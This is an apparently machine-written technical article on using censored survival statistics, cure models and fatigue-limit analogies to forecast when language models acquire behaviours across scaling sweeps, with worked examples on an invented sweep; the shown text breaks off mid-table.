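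When some runs succeed, the estimate of the mean is the total number of training steps across all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. At 0.32 billion parameters this is about 32,950 steps divided by two, or roughly 16,500, while the true mean is 11,400. The estimate is too high because the hazard in this sweep starts close to zero and then rises, and the formula counts the early steps the same as later ones even though runs had almost no chance of succeeding in them.

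The scatter shows the same problem. A constant hazard implies a standard deviation of 0.56 in log10 cost, more than twice the value in the sweep. This calculation is useful for catching a gross error in a computer fit, but not for making the forecast.

### Checking the shape of the distribution

The log-normal distribution is an assumption, and a Kaplan–Meier curve lets a researcher check it. The curve estimates the survivor function directly from the runs, without assuming any formula for the distribution. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) gives the estimate as

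S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

where d is the number of events at a given time and n is the number of cases still under observation just before it. The curve steps down at each event and is flat in between.

For the four runs at 0.32 billion parameters, the curve starts at 1, drops to 0.75 at 5,010 steps and to 0.5 at 7,940, and ends at the budget of 10,000. Simple counting gives these values, but the formula becomes useful when runs stop at different times. Suppose the third-fastest run at 1 billion parameters crashes at 3,000 steps. The two faster runs have already brought the curve down to 0.5, and the crash leaves it there while reducing n from two to one. Discarding the crashed run would have lowered the curve to a third, as if two-thirds of the runs had succeeded by then.

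A useful first plot shows a survival curve for each model size on a logarithmic time axis. Under an accelerated failure-time model, the curves all have the same shape, and changing the model size only shifts them sideways. If the curves for small models are much more spread out than those for large ones, a single σ for all sizes is wrong. A curve that levels off well above zero may mean that some runs would never succeed.

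With four runs per size, individual curves are too coarse to show much, so it helps to pool them. The researcher subtracts the fitted line from every log cost, and from the log budget of every failed run, and draws one Kaplan–Meier curve of the differences. For the invented sweep, using the rounded line, the result is:

| Log cost minus line | Runs still at risk | Successes | Curve after the step | Log-normal fit |
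|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| −0.1 | 12 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The four failures at 0.1 billion parameters drop out at −0.5, before the first step, and the two at 0.32 billion drop out at 0, between the second and third steps. At every step, the log-normal value lies between the curve's levels before and after it, so there is no sign of a bad fit.

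The usual alternative is the Weibull distribution, whose survivor function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. If k is 1 the hazard is constant, and if k is above 1 it keeps rising. A log-normal hazard rises and then falls, so a run that has failed for a very long time becomes less likely to succeed in the next step.

A Weibull fit to the invented sweep gives a slope of −0.99, a shape of about 2.2 and a forecast of 36 steps. The log-normal fits slightly better, but the difference in log-likelihood is only 0.7, so we can't tell from fourteen successes which distribution is right. The two also give fairly similar predictions for the failed runs. For a run at 0.32 billion parameters that has failed for 10,000 steps, the chance of success within another 10,000 is 83 per cent under the log-normal and 89 per cent under the Weibull. When two reasonable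 distributions give very different forecasts, the researcher should report both.

Medical studies more often use the Cox proportional hazards model, which suits this problem less well. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, a 2026 study of open-source communities, explains that a Cox model leaves the baseline hazard unspecified and estimates only how much each predictor multiplies it. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose between a log-normal and a Weibull distribution. But the usual estimate of the baseline hazard is zero before the first observed event, which in the invented sweep is at about 160 steps. The model can't predict that a behaviour will be acquired sooner than that, even though the true figure at 100 billion parameters is 32 steps.

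### Timeouts in algorithm-runtime research

Computer scientists who predict how long algorithms will run have had the same problem for decades. A solver for a hard logic or scheduling problem may finish in a second or run for days, so researchers stop it at a cutoff. Hutter and colleagues report that most earlier work on runtime prediction treated a stopped run as if it had finished at the cutoff.

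Hutter and colleagues compared four treatments of stopped runs on nine benchmarks: dropping them, recording the cutoff as the running time, using the method of Schmee and Hahn, and using their own version of that method with random draws. The original runs had a limit of 300 seconds. They imposed lower cutoffs on the training data so they could check predictions against running times that the methods had not been given. They predicted running times with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

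With one fixed cutoff for all runs, dropping the stopped runs gave the largest errors and consistently underestimated running times. Entering the cutoff as the running time of each stopped run gave good predictions up to the cutoff but not beyond it. Both versions of Schmee and Hahn's method gave the lowest errors, and their predictions were unbiased up to about twice the cutoff. Hutter and colleagues remark that a factor of two is not much when running times vary by orders of magnitude.

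They also tried a different cutoff for each problem, equal to the time that the best of 1,000 solver settings needed on it. This greatly improved predictions of long running times, so they recommend varying the cutoff. With these cutoffs, treating the cutoff as a stopped run's actual running time was often worse than dropping the run, while the Schmee–Hahn versions still had the lowest errors. A scaling sweep could similarly give some small models a much larger budget.

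Entering the cutoff as the cost of each failed run can skew a scaling fit's forecast for the large model, even when that model's cost is far below the budget. The finding that this shortcut is adequate below the cutoff comes from a random forest, which predicts from similar cases, so errors among slow runs have little effect on its predictions for fast ones. A scaling fit that uses a straight line has one slope for all model sizes, so errors among the small models change the forecast for the large one.

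Eggensperger and colleagues replaced the forest with neural networks and trained them directly on the Tobit likelihood. They first tested the networks on four artificial functions with known true values, so they could add noise, censor some of the high values and measure the error exactly. The table shows typical prediction errors on two of the functions when censoring began at the 80th percentile, their mildest setting.

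| Treatment of censored values | Branin function | Camelback function |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the cutoff | 24.6 | 15.3 |
| Drop them | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| Schmee–Hahn, five rounds | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Tobit likelihood | 8.2 | 8.7 |

On the other two functions, dropping the censored values worked about as well as the Tobit likelihood, and with heavier censoring of the Branin function it worked slightly better (21.4 against 22.8). Eggensperger and colleagues explain that dropping can work well if the remaining data contain enough information. Which of the two shortcuts was worse also depended on the function, so neither is a safe default. Schmee and Hahn's method took five times as long to train because each round needed a new network.

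They then tested the methods on real running times. One task was to predict, from a logic solver's settings, how many steps it would need, with a cutoff of 10,000 steps. The other was to predict, from a neural network's settings, how many seconds it would need to reach a preset accuracy, which is close to an acquisition cost. The cutoff there was 100 seconds. On both tasks the Tobit likelihood gave the smallest errors and the best ranking of settings. With more training data, the Tobit fit's errors stayed level or fell, while the other treatments' errors grew on the solver task and stayed level on the network task.

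These studies support using a censored likelihood, but neither tests a forecast like the one at 100 billion parameters. Eggensperger and colleagues reduced every value above the cutoff to the cutoff before measuring errors on the real tasks, so those results don't measure accuracy above the cutoff. Both studies also drew their test cases from the same range of settings or problems as their training cases, whereas a scaling forecast goes outside the range of model sizes used in the fit.

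### When an average with a cap is legitimate

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* doesn't fit a cost curve, but its way of reporting failures is worth copying. When no run in a group reached the accuracy threshold within 50,000 epochs, it reports the time as ">50K". It also gives an average over all runs that counts each failure as 50,000 epochs, which statisticians call a restricted mean.

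The restricted mean equals the area under the survivor curve up to the cap. The data fully determine this area because every run was observed up to 50,000 epochs. The ordinary mean also depends on what happens after the cap, so a Kaplan–Meier curve gives no well-defined mean when the largest observation is censored, as Eggensperger and colleagues note.

When recipes are compared under one budget, averaging only the successful runs can be badly misleading, and the restricted mean can correct this. With nine-layer models, two of ten runs succeeded under the modified recipe and nine of ten under the ordinary one. The successful runs took 3,800 epochs on average under the modified recipe and 14,378 under the ordinary one, which makes the modified recipe look almost four times faster. The restricted means are 40,760 epochs for the modified recipe and 17,940 for the ordinary one, which puts the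 ordinary recipe well ahead.

The restricted mean is misleading when read as the typical number of epochs needed to acquire the behaviour. In another group, nine of ten runs succeeded after an average of 911 epochs, and the tenth failed. The restricted mean is 5,820, more than six times the average of the successful runs, and most of it comes from the failed run, which is entered at the cap of 50,000 epochs. If the cap had been 100,000 and the tenth run had still failed, the restricted mean would have been 10,820, with no change in the other nine runs.

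Fitting a curve to restricted means repeats the error of entering the budget as the value for failed runs. In the invented sweep, with a cap of 10,000 steps, the restricted mean is 10,000 at 0.1 billion parameters, about 8,240 at 0.32 billion and 360 at 10 billion. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five means gives a forecast of 83 steps at 100 billion, where the true mean is 36. The restricted means for the small models are correct, but the cap flattens the curve.

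### Censored fits in scaling studies

Published censored regressions of acquisition cost on model size are rare. Song and Ye's main curves, for instance, use only the runs that finished. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), a study of grokking, does include a censored fit. It covers 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training. Each combination had one seed and ran for up to 150,000 steps. 297 runs reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples, 59 ran out of steps before doing so, and 28 diverged.

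Kataria's main power law is fitted only to the 297 successful runs. It has the number of steps falling as width to the power −0.27 (standard error 0.10). The widest networks were four times as wide as the narrowest, with nearly ten times as many parameters, so the exponent implies that they needed about 31 per cent fewer steps.

As a check, Kataria fitted a Weibull accelerated failure-time model to all 356 runs that did not diverge, treating the 59 failures as right-censored. A scaling forecast needs this method, with width among the predictors. But Kataria reports only that the coefficients have the same signs as in the headline fit, that the shape parameter is 1.4, and that the concordance is 0.71. Without the width exponent from this fit, readers can't tell how much including the failures changes the estimated effect of model size.

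Concordance is the probability that a fitted model correctly ranks a random pair by which event came first, with 0.5 as chance. It doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the invented sweep, model size is the only predictor and every fitted line slopes down, so all the lines rank the runs identically and have the same concordance, even though their forecasts are 13, 32, 42 and 66 steps.

The Weibull shape of 1.4 probably reflects differences between combinations that the power law misses, rather than changes in a single network's chance of success during training. Kataria reads it as a mildly rising hazard, meaning that a network's transition speeds up once it begins, but the spread between seeds makes this doubtful. When Kataria reran ten combinations with five seeds each, the times typically varied by only 8 per cent between seeds. That would correspond to a shape of about 15, whereas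 a shape of 1.4 implies far more scatter.

The failure rate also varied with weight decay. Fewer than 60 per cent of runs succeeded at the lowest setting, while nearly all did at the two highest. If the failed runs were just slow, leaving them out makes learning at low weight decay look faster than it is, and the published weight decay exponent of −0.64 is too shallow. The width exponent may be less biased if failures were about equally common at every width, but that would not apply to a sweep in which small models fail most often.

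## Why small models fail: evidence from training experiments

A censored fit treats every failed run as one that would have acquired the behaviour eventually. In the invented sweep that is true by construction. In a real sweep it depends on why the runs failed, and there are four main possibilities:

- Too little training: the run would have succeeded with a larger budget.
- An unlucky seed: the run failed, but others of the same size succeed.
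- Competition from other tasks: the model could learn the behaviour by itself, but the rest of its training data gets in the way.
- Too little capacity: no run of that size succeeds, whatever the seed or the budget.

All four can produce the same logged result, a score that stays flat until the training budget runs out. To tell them apart, researchers have trained many seeds at each size, changed the training data, and altered networks' internals during training.

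### Abilities that appear at random times

Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 143,000 training steps per run. In one test, the model gets a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number. It passes if it assigns the highest probability to the missing number as the next token (a word or part of a word).

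All ten seeds passed by the last checkpoint at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some seeds at smaller sizes never did. The step at which a seed first passed varied randomly within each size and was earlier on average in the larger models.

A perfect record on one prompt makes the larger models look more reliable than they are. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts of the same kind on the 410-million-parameter models, they analysed only the seeds that solved every prompt, and their results list seven of the ten. They also note that at about 124 million parameters, most seeds often lack the harder ability of indirect object identification, such as working out whether a sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary" or "John". The size at which every seed succeeds therefore depends on the task and on how strict the test is.

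Their plot shows the average learning time at each size as a dashed line and marks failed seeds with grey crosses, but they do not explain how they handled the failures when averaging. Leaving failed seeds out, or treating them as if they had learned at the last checkpoint, would flatten the line, so it would be unwise to estimate a scaling exponent from it. The finding that larger models learn sooner would still hold, because a correct average would show the small models learning even later.

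Baherwani and colleagues attribute the random timing to attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head spreads its weight over the earlier tokens and takes more information from those with more weight. To repeat a sequence, the model needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the right token to copy. These attention patterns are sparse, with nearly all the weight on a few positions. Before training, the weight is spread almost evenly, and a small shift towards the right position probably barely improves the model's predictions. The probability of the correct answer therefore stays close to zero for a long time and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next.

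To test this explanation, they compared the last checkpoint before each ability appeared with the first one after it. They ran the same prompt through both and, one head at a time, replaced the earlier model's attention pattern with the later model's. They then picked the 16 heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the patterns in all 16 together recovered most of the later model's performance. The earlier model could therefore already do most of the task when these heads attended to the right tokens.

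This test needs a later checkpoint that has the ability, so it gives no direct evidence about the seeds that never acquired it. Baherwani and colleagues provide closer evidence from an artificial task, in which they trained small Transformers to predict how rows of coloured cells change under simple local rules. With rows of 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bias that pushed each attention head towards the relevant cells, the same kind of model began to learn after about 100 steps. The unaided networks were therefore large enough, but had not found the right pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have found it with more steps.

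In these artificial tasks, adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Adding layers helped less reliably, and networks with 8 or 12 layers had not learned one task after 10,000 steps even though a single layer can solve it. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how likely a model is to learn a task.

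### Lucky neurons

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied the same idea, that a larger network gets more chances, on a much larger scale. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* reports about 200,000 training runs on a puzzle called sparse parity. In this puzzle, k of n switches control a light, and flipping any one of those k turns it on or off. The network gets examples of switch settings with the state of the light, and has to predict the light for new settings. Any group of fewer than k switches gives no information about the light, so the examples look like noise until the network has found all k.

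The experiments used between 50 and 300 switches, of which three or four mattered. The researchers varied the network's width, the number of neurons in its one hidden layer, from 10 to 100,000, and the number of examples from 100 to a million. They trained 50 networks at each setting and counted a run as a success if its error on unseen examples fell to 10 per cent or less within 100,000 steps. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps.

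They also prove a limit on what training can achieve. For an idealised kind of training with noisy updates, there is always some choice of the k switches for which

chance of learning anything ≤ 2 × r × T × m / C(n, k)

Here r is the number of parameters, T the number of steps, m the number of examples (ignoring logarithmic factors), and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k switches from n. In the paper's experiments, C(n, k) ranges from 19,600 to about 331 million. The limit is far too loose to predict real success rates, but it shows how one resource can make up for another. For example, halving the parameters and doubling the steps leaves the limit unchanged. The invented sweep has the same trade-off, since size times steps is constant.

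Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit of width as a parallel search. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few neurons' weights make the right switches easier to find. Suppose one neuron in a thousand starts with such weights. A network of 100 neurons then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a neuron, a network of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a network of 10,000 is almost certain to contain one. The success rate therefore rises smoothly with size, without a threshold.

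In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 100 neurons, then kept only the five with the largest weights. They reset these five to their original starting values and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, whereas most networks of the same size with new random starting values did not. Since all these five-neuron networks have the same capacity, the difference must come from their starting values.

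In the theory, an unlucky neuron needs more examples to find the right switches, so a narrow network with a small, fixed data set may never succeed, however long it trains. In the experiments, networks with barely enough examples did succeed, but only after many more steps. Too little data can therefore either delay success or prevent it.

### How the chance of success changes with size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) plotted the share of seeds that succeeded at each model size for Transformers learning to add. They trained 200 seeds at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer in one series, and the depth from 1 to 12 layers in another. Each run lasted up to 30,000 steps.

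At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer numbers and one with low accuracy. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, which would look like sudden emergence on an ordinary scaling plot. But the share of runs that exceeded 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

A researcher who trains one model per size can easily mistake this gradual rise for a threshold. If the true success rates at four sizes are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, one run at each size has a 54 per cent chance of producing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. A second researcher with different seeds might see an equally clean threshold at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found in their own runs that some seeds gave a sudden jump with size and others a nearly straight line.

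The researchers also checked whether the two groups were an artefact of marking each answer right or wrong. They switched to a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups.

However, the split appeared abruptly. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in the depth series and at two heads in the width series. Zhao and colleagues call this size the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. They found a similar limit on a counting task, where one-layer models of every width failed on sequences longer than those in training, despite near-perfect accuracy at the training length.

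This is the most direct evidence in these four studies for failure through lack of capacity, and obtaining it takes many seeds. If all 200 seeds at one size fail, the true success rate is below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If there are only four seeds and all fail, as at 0.1 billion parameters in the invented sweep, the true rate could be as high as 53 per cent at the same confidence level.

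The success rate can rise gradually with model size even when no failure is permanent. In the invented sweep, every run would eventually succeed, but the fitted line and scatter imply that within 10,000 steps, 1 per cent of runs succeed at 0.1 billion parameters, 50 per cent at 0.32 billion and 99 per cent at 1 billion. With a budget of 100,000 steps, the rate at 0.1 billion would be 99 per cent. If the failures were permanent, a larger budget would not change the success rates.

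Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their addition runs with more training steps. More steps might not have helped the failed runs, because all the models had already mastered the training lengths and had few errors left to learn from. Late improvement is still possible, though, as in grokking.

Training large language models with hundreds of seeds is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the pretrained 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random resets for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's results.

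When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the training mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. Guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. With 10 per cent exam questions, some models scored near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent exam questions, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or higher. The models therefore mainly learned the answer format, and how reliably they learned it depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture.

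When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around or above 25 per cent, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their size. But the larger models were trained for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for only two, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training.

A run can also fail because the model learns a different rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives the same answer for every question in the training data but a different answer for the test sentences.

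Researchers trained 80 models of each size, each with a different random seed, for 600,000 steps. Three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on the test sentences, and few reached 100. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they always applied a simpler rule, which also fits all the training questions. More steps would therefore probably not have corrected those runs, which failed because of their seeds, since most models of the same size succeeded.

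### Competition from other tasks

Language models learn many tasks at once, and this can prevent a small model from learning one that it has the capacity for. Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for a model's average loss on text:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants. As D grows without limit, B/D^β vanishes but A/N^α remains, so each model size has a loss floor that more data cannot lower. A larger model has a lower floor. It never reaches that floor with finite data, but it can get below the floor of a much smaller model.

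Huang and colleagues quote exponents close to 0.5. If both are exactly 0.5 and the large model's compute is divided optimally between size and data, the size and data terms in its loss are equal. Its loss above L₀ is then 2A/√N, where N is its size. A model less than a quarter of that size would stay above this loss however long it trained.

This argument depends on the formula holding for unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues concede that it may not. It also applies only to average loss, so we can't use it to identify which tasks a small model would miss. To study that, they trained simple linear networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some of which appeared in the data much more often than others. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N most useful features, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task times its importance to that task.

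In the simplest version, each task needs one feature, so a network of width 10 should learn the ten most common tasks and none of the others. The trained networks matched this prediction closely. Such a network could learn the eleventh task, but only in place of a more common one. In the full version, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million for networks of six widths. The networks did not improve on the tasks they had not learned by step 100,000.

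A proposed explanation for why small models fail to learn rare tasks is interference from common ones. Each example of a rare task moves the parameters slightly towards solving it, and the common examples that follow can move them back. In a narrow network, the common tasks still have errors to correct, so their updates are large enough to undo the progress on the rare task. A wide network has learned the common tasks almost completely, so their updates are small and more of the progress lasts until the next rare example. In a model with one neuron and two tasks, progress on the rare task is multiplied by about e^(−2ηG) over G steps on the common task, where η is the learning rate.

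To test this, they withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved after each such batch but lost the gain before the next one. Wide networks kept more of the gain and added to it with later batches.

The same pattern appeared in language models. Huang and colleagues used the open OLMo recipe to train models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two invented tasks to the text, in which 100 randomly chosen tokens each stood for a number from 0 to 99. One task was to predict whether the first of two tokens stood for a smaller number than the second. The other was to add the two numbers and drop any hundreds. They kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model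 could not pass by memorising. The insertion rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower insertion rates than smaller models could. Huang and colleagues also plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on general text. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so the larger ones differed only in learning faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from the curve one by one, and their loss on the task levelled off.

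The most important result of the four studies for a scaling fit is that the same models learned the same task late when it was common and apparently never learned it when it was rare. That failure may not be permanent, because these models trained for only about 50,000 steps. Huang and colleagues extended training tenfold only for the linear networks, and they acknowledge that they did not test language models trained on far more data than is usual for their size.

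They also stress that post-training (any training after the main run) can still teach a small model a task it failed to learn from the original mixture, so "never" always refers to a particular training recipe. They suggest that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than using a larger model. The Qwen2.5 results fit this, since a larger share of exam questions was enough for all 80 small models to succeed.

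The distinction matters for forecasts about dangerous behaviours. If most of the fine-tuning data shows the behaviour, other tasks compete with it much less than in pretraining, the main training run on general text. A small model that never acquires a dangerous behaviour in pretraining may acquire it quickly from a few thousand targeted examples. In that case, the failed pretraining run is no evidence of how much fine-tuning the model would need.

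### Which failures are delays

The four causes make different predictions about what would turn a failed run into a successful one:

| Cause | Longer training | New seeds | More examples of the task in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Success | Little change | Earlier success |
| Unlucky seed | Success in some cases | Success for some seeds | Success for more seeds |
| Competition | No change | Little change, except near the threshold size | Success |
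| Too little capacity | No change | No change | No change |

Too little training is the only explanation that clearly predicts a delay, which is the case a censored fit is designed for. Too little capacity predicts permanent failure, and so does competition, but only if the data mixture stays the same. An unlucky seed can cause either a delay or permanent failure. The small Pythia models that had not yet found the right attention pattern may just have needed more training, whereas the six-layer models that had settled on the wrong grammatical rule were probably stuck.

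The causes can also combine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when tasks compete for a model's limited capacity, its starting values and data order influence which ones it learns. Near the threshold size, the effect of competition would then look like luck, because some seeds would succeed and others would fail on the same data.

In the invented sweep, two of the four runs at 0.32 billion parameters succeeded, so models of that size have enough capacity, and competition does not rule out success there. The other two runs were either slow or unlucky. All four runs at 0.1 billion failed, and any of the causes could explain those failures.

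The censored forecast of 32 steps holds if all six failures in the sweep were only slow runs. If none of the six would ever have learned, the forecast of 42 steps from the fourteen successes alone is the right one for a run that does learn. A forecaster would then also need to estimate the chance that a run learns at all, which takes a different statistical model.

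## Testing whether a model needs longer or would never learn

The censored fits used so far assume that every run would acquire the behaviour after a finite amount of training, even if that amount is far beyond the budget. If some runs would never acquire it, the forecaster needs a statistical model that allows for this. Medical statisticians have one for diseases that never recur in some patients, and engineers have one for metals that never break under light enough loads. Both can be applied to training runs, but they can lead to quite different forecasts.

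### A share of runs that never learns

The medical version is the mixture cure model, which dates from the 1940s. As Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, set it out, the population consists of cured patients, who will never relapse, and uncured ones, who eventually will. For training runs, the survivor function becomes

p + (1 − p) S(t)

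Here p is the never-learner fraction, the share of runs that would not acquire the behaviour however long they trained, and S(t) is the survivor function for the runs that would. As training continues, S(t) falls to zero and the whole curve levels off at p. If p is zero, this is the ordinary model.

In a scaling sweep, p has to depend on model size. A simple choice is

log(p / (1 − p)) = c − d log N

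which takes p smoothly from near 1 for small models to near 0 for large ones if d is positive. The runs that do learn still follow a straight line with scatter. A run that succeeds contributes its usual density times (1 − p) to the likelihood, and a run that fails contributes p + (1 − p)S(t) at its budget.

Only two sizes in the invented sweep have failures, so it is simpler to give each its own p. In the best fit, p is about 7 per cent for 0.32 billion parameters and 100 per cent for 0.1 billion. The forecast for 100 billion parameters is 33 steps, compared with 32 from the ordinary censored fit.

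The estimate of 100 per cent is as wrong as it could be, since all four runs at 0.1 billion would have succeeded eventually. It arises because four failures out of four are always slightly more probable under a larger p. But the fit barely improves, with a likelihood only 1.06 times that of the ordinary model, which has two fewer parameters. A researcher who reported the estimate without this comparison would present four unfinished runs as evidence that small models cannot learn.

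Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also warn against using a cure model to classify individuals. Nobody observes which cases are cured, so the model describes only the proportion that are. Even with a good estimate of p at 0.32 billion parameters, we could not tell which of the two failed runs was stuck.

### A size below which no run learns

Suppose instead that every model below some size lacks the capacity for the behaviour, and that models just above it learn very slowly. The threshold model is

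log cost = a − b log(N − N0), if N is above N0

and the cost is infinite if N is at or below N0, the threshold size. For models much larger than N0, subtracting it makes little difference and the curve is an ordinary power law. As N comes down towards N0, the cost rises without limit.

Studies of grokking have found this pattern by varying the amount of data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network learning modular addition took about 3,500 steps to generalise when its data set was just large enough. With more data it took about 500, and with less it only memorised its examples. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) gives a reason to expect the slowdown. Near the point where the long-run outcome of training switches from one solution to another, the two solutions are almost equally stable, so training moves slowly between them.

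These are thresholds in data. There is less evidence for thresholds in model size, apart from the minimum capacity found in the addition experiments with 200 seeds. An apparent threshold can also result from running too few seeds. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 parameters, single runs suggested a hard "wall" in what the networks could learn. The wall disappeared when the researchers ran many seeds, and they now report only success rates computed over ten or more seeds.

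The threshold formula comes from metal fatigue testing, in which engineers load a specimen repeatedly at a fixed stress and count the cycles until it breaks. If it is still intact when the test ends, they call it a runout. *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (Meeker, Escobar and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. The simplest rule it describes is Basquin's from 1910, a power law in which the number of cycles falls as stress rises. In 1914 Stromeyer subtracted a constant, the fatigue limit, from the stress before taking the logarithm. A specimen loaded below this limit would never break. Stromeyer's equation becomes the threshold model above when model size replaces stress and training steps replace cycles.

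Engineers still disagree about whether fatigue limits exist. According to Meeker and colleagues, most engineers believe in them for steel and some titanium alloys but not for soft metals such as aluminium and copper, and some engineers reject them altogether. Every test ends, so a specimen that survives might have failed in a longer test, just as a model that doesn't learn a behaviour during a scaling sweep might have learned it with more training.

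A good fit does not settle whether a model needs longer or would never learn. Sawlan, Scavino and Tempone (2023), in *Modeling metallic fatigue data using the Birnbaum-Saunders distribution*, fitted several fatigue-limit models to 85 tests of an aluminium alloy, 12 of which were runouts. The estimated limit was between 33.1 and 36.2 thousand pounds per square inch, depending on the distribution they assumed for the scatter. That range is fairly narrow, even though most engineers think aluminium has no fatigue limit. Similarly, fitting a scaling formula that contains N0 produces an estimate of N0 whether or not such a limit exists.

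### A threshold that varies between runs

Meeker and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that all specimens of a metal share one fatigue limit, because specimens differ in surface finish and internal stress. *Estimating Fatigue Curves With the Random Fatigue-Limit Model* (Pascual, 1997; journal version with Meeker, 1999) gives each specimen its own limit, drawn from a distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the rest of the curve by maximum likelihood.

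For training runs, each seed would have its own threshold size. If log N0 is normal with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0, the never-learner fraction at size N is the probability that a run's threshold is above N:

p(N) = 1 − Φ((log N − μ0)/σ0)

The random threshold makes the cure fraction fall smoothly with model size, much as success rates rise smoothly in experiments with many seeds. If the median threshold is 0.1 billion parameters and σ0 is 0.3, half the runs at 0.1 billion would never learn, compared with about 5 per cent at 0.32 billion and almost none at 1 billion.

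Unlike the cure model, the random-threshold model predicts that the amount of training needed varies more between seeds as models get smaller. With those numbers, about two-thirds of seeds have thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 billion parameters. Under the invented sweep's rule with N0 subtracted, moving the threshold across this range changes the training needed by a factor of 2.3 at 0.32 billion parameters, but by less than 2 per cent at 10 billion. Fatigue lives also usually become more scattered at low stress. In Kataria's grokking runs, times typically varied by 8 per cent between seeds, but the variation was largest, at 18 per cent, for a configuration close to the boundary beyond which networks did not grok within the budget. Widening scatter therefore suggests that a threshold may be near, though a curve that bends without a threshold can also produce it.

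Even a data set far larger than a typical sweep can leave room for argument about whether a limit exists. In one well-known example, researchers bent 125 specimens of a carbon-fibre laminate, 25 at each of five stress levels. Ten were runouts, eight at the lowest stress and two at the next. The points clearly curve on logarithmic axes. Pascual and Meeker analysed these data in 1999, and Sawlan and colleagues have since fitted them with a fixed fatigue limit. In their review, Meeker and colleagues instead fitted a curve with no limit and found good agreement with the observed lives at every stress level.

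A high share of runouts also doesn't show that many specimens are immune. In tests of a titanium alloy that the review also analyses, 28 of 37 specimens at the lowest stress were still intact after at least 30 million cycles. Meeker and colleagues fitted a model with a limit and estimated that only 6 per cent of specimens at that stress would never break. That estimate depends on the assumed curve, because it describes what happens after every test has ended.

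The review recommends fitting several statistical models and comparing them. It accepts a model with a limit even where no limit exists, provided that the model fits well and isn't used to extrapolate to untested stresses. A scaling forecast always extrapolates in size, which corresponds to stress here, so it doesn't meet that condition. But it extrapolates to larger sizes, away from the threshold, and the review considers the plain power law appropriate at high stress. The small models near the threshold cause the difficulty.

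### What a threshold does to the forecast

To see the effect, change the rule behind the invented sweep to

log10 cost = 3.5 − log10(N − 0.2)

with N in billions of parameters. Keep the scatter the same and raise the budget to 100,000 steps. The typical cost is now 27,200 steps at 0.32 billion parameters, 3,950 at 1 billion, 1,070 at 3.2 billion and 323 at 10 billion. All sixteen of those runs succeed. The four at 0.1 billion are below the threshold and never will. At 100 billion parameters the true cost is still 32 steps.

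| Fit to the threshold sweep | Slope | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, failures treated as slow runs | −1.38 | 10 |
| Straight line, successes only | −1.27 | 15 |
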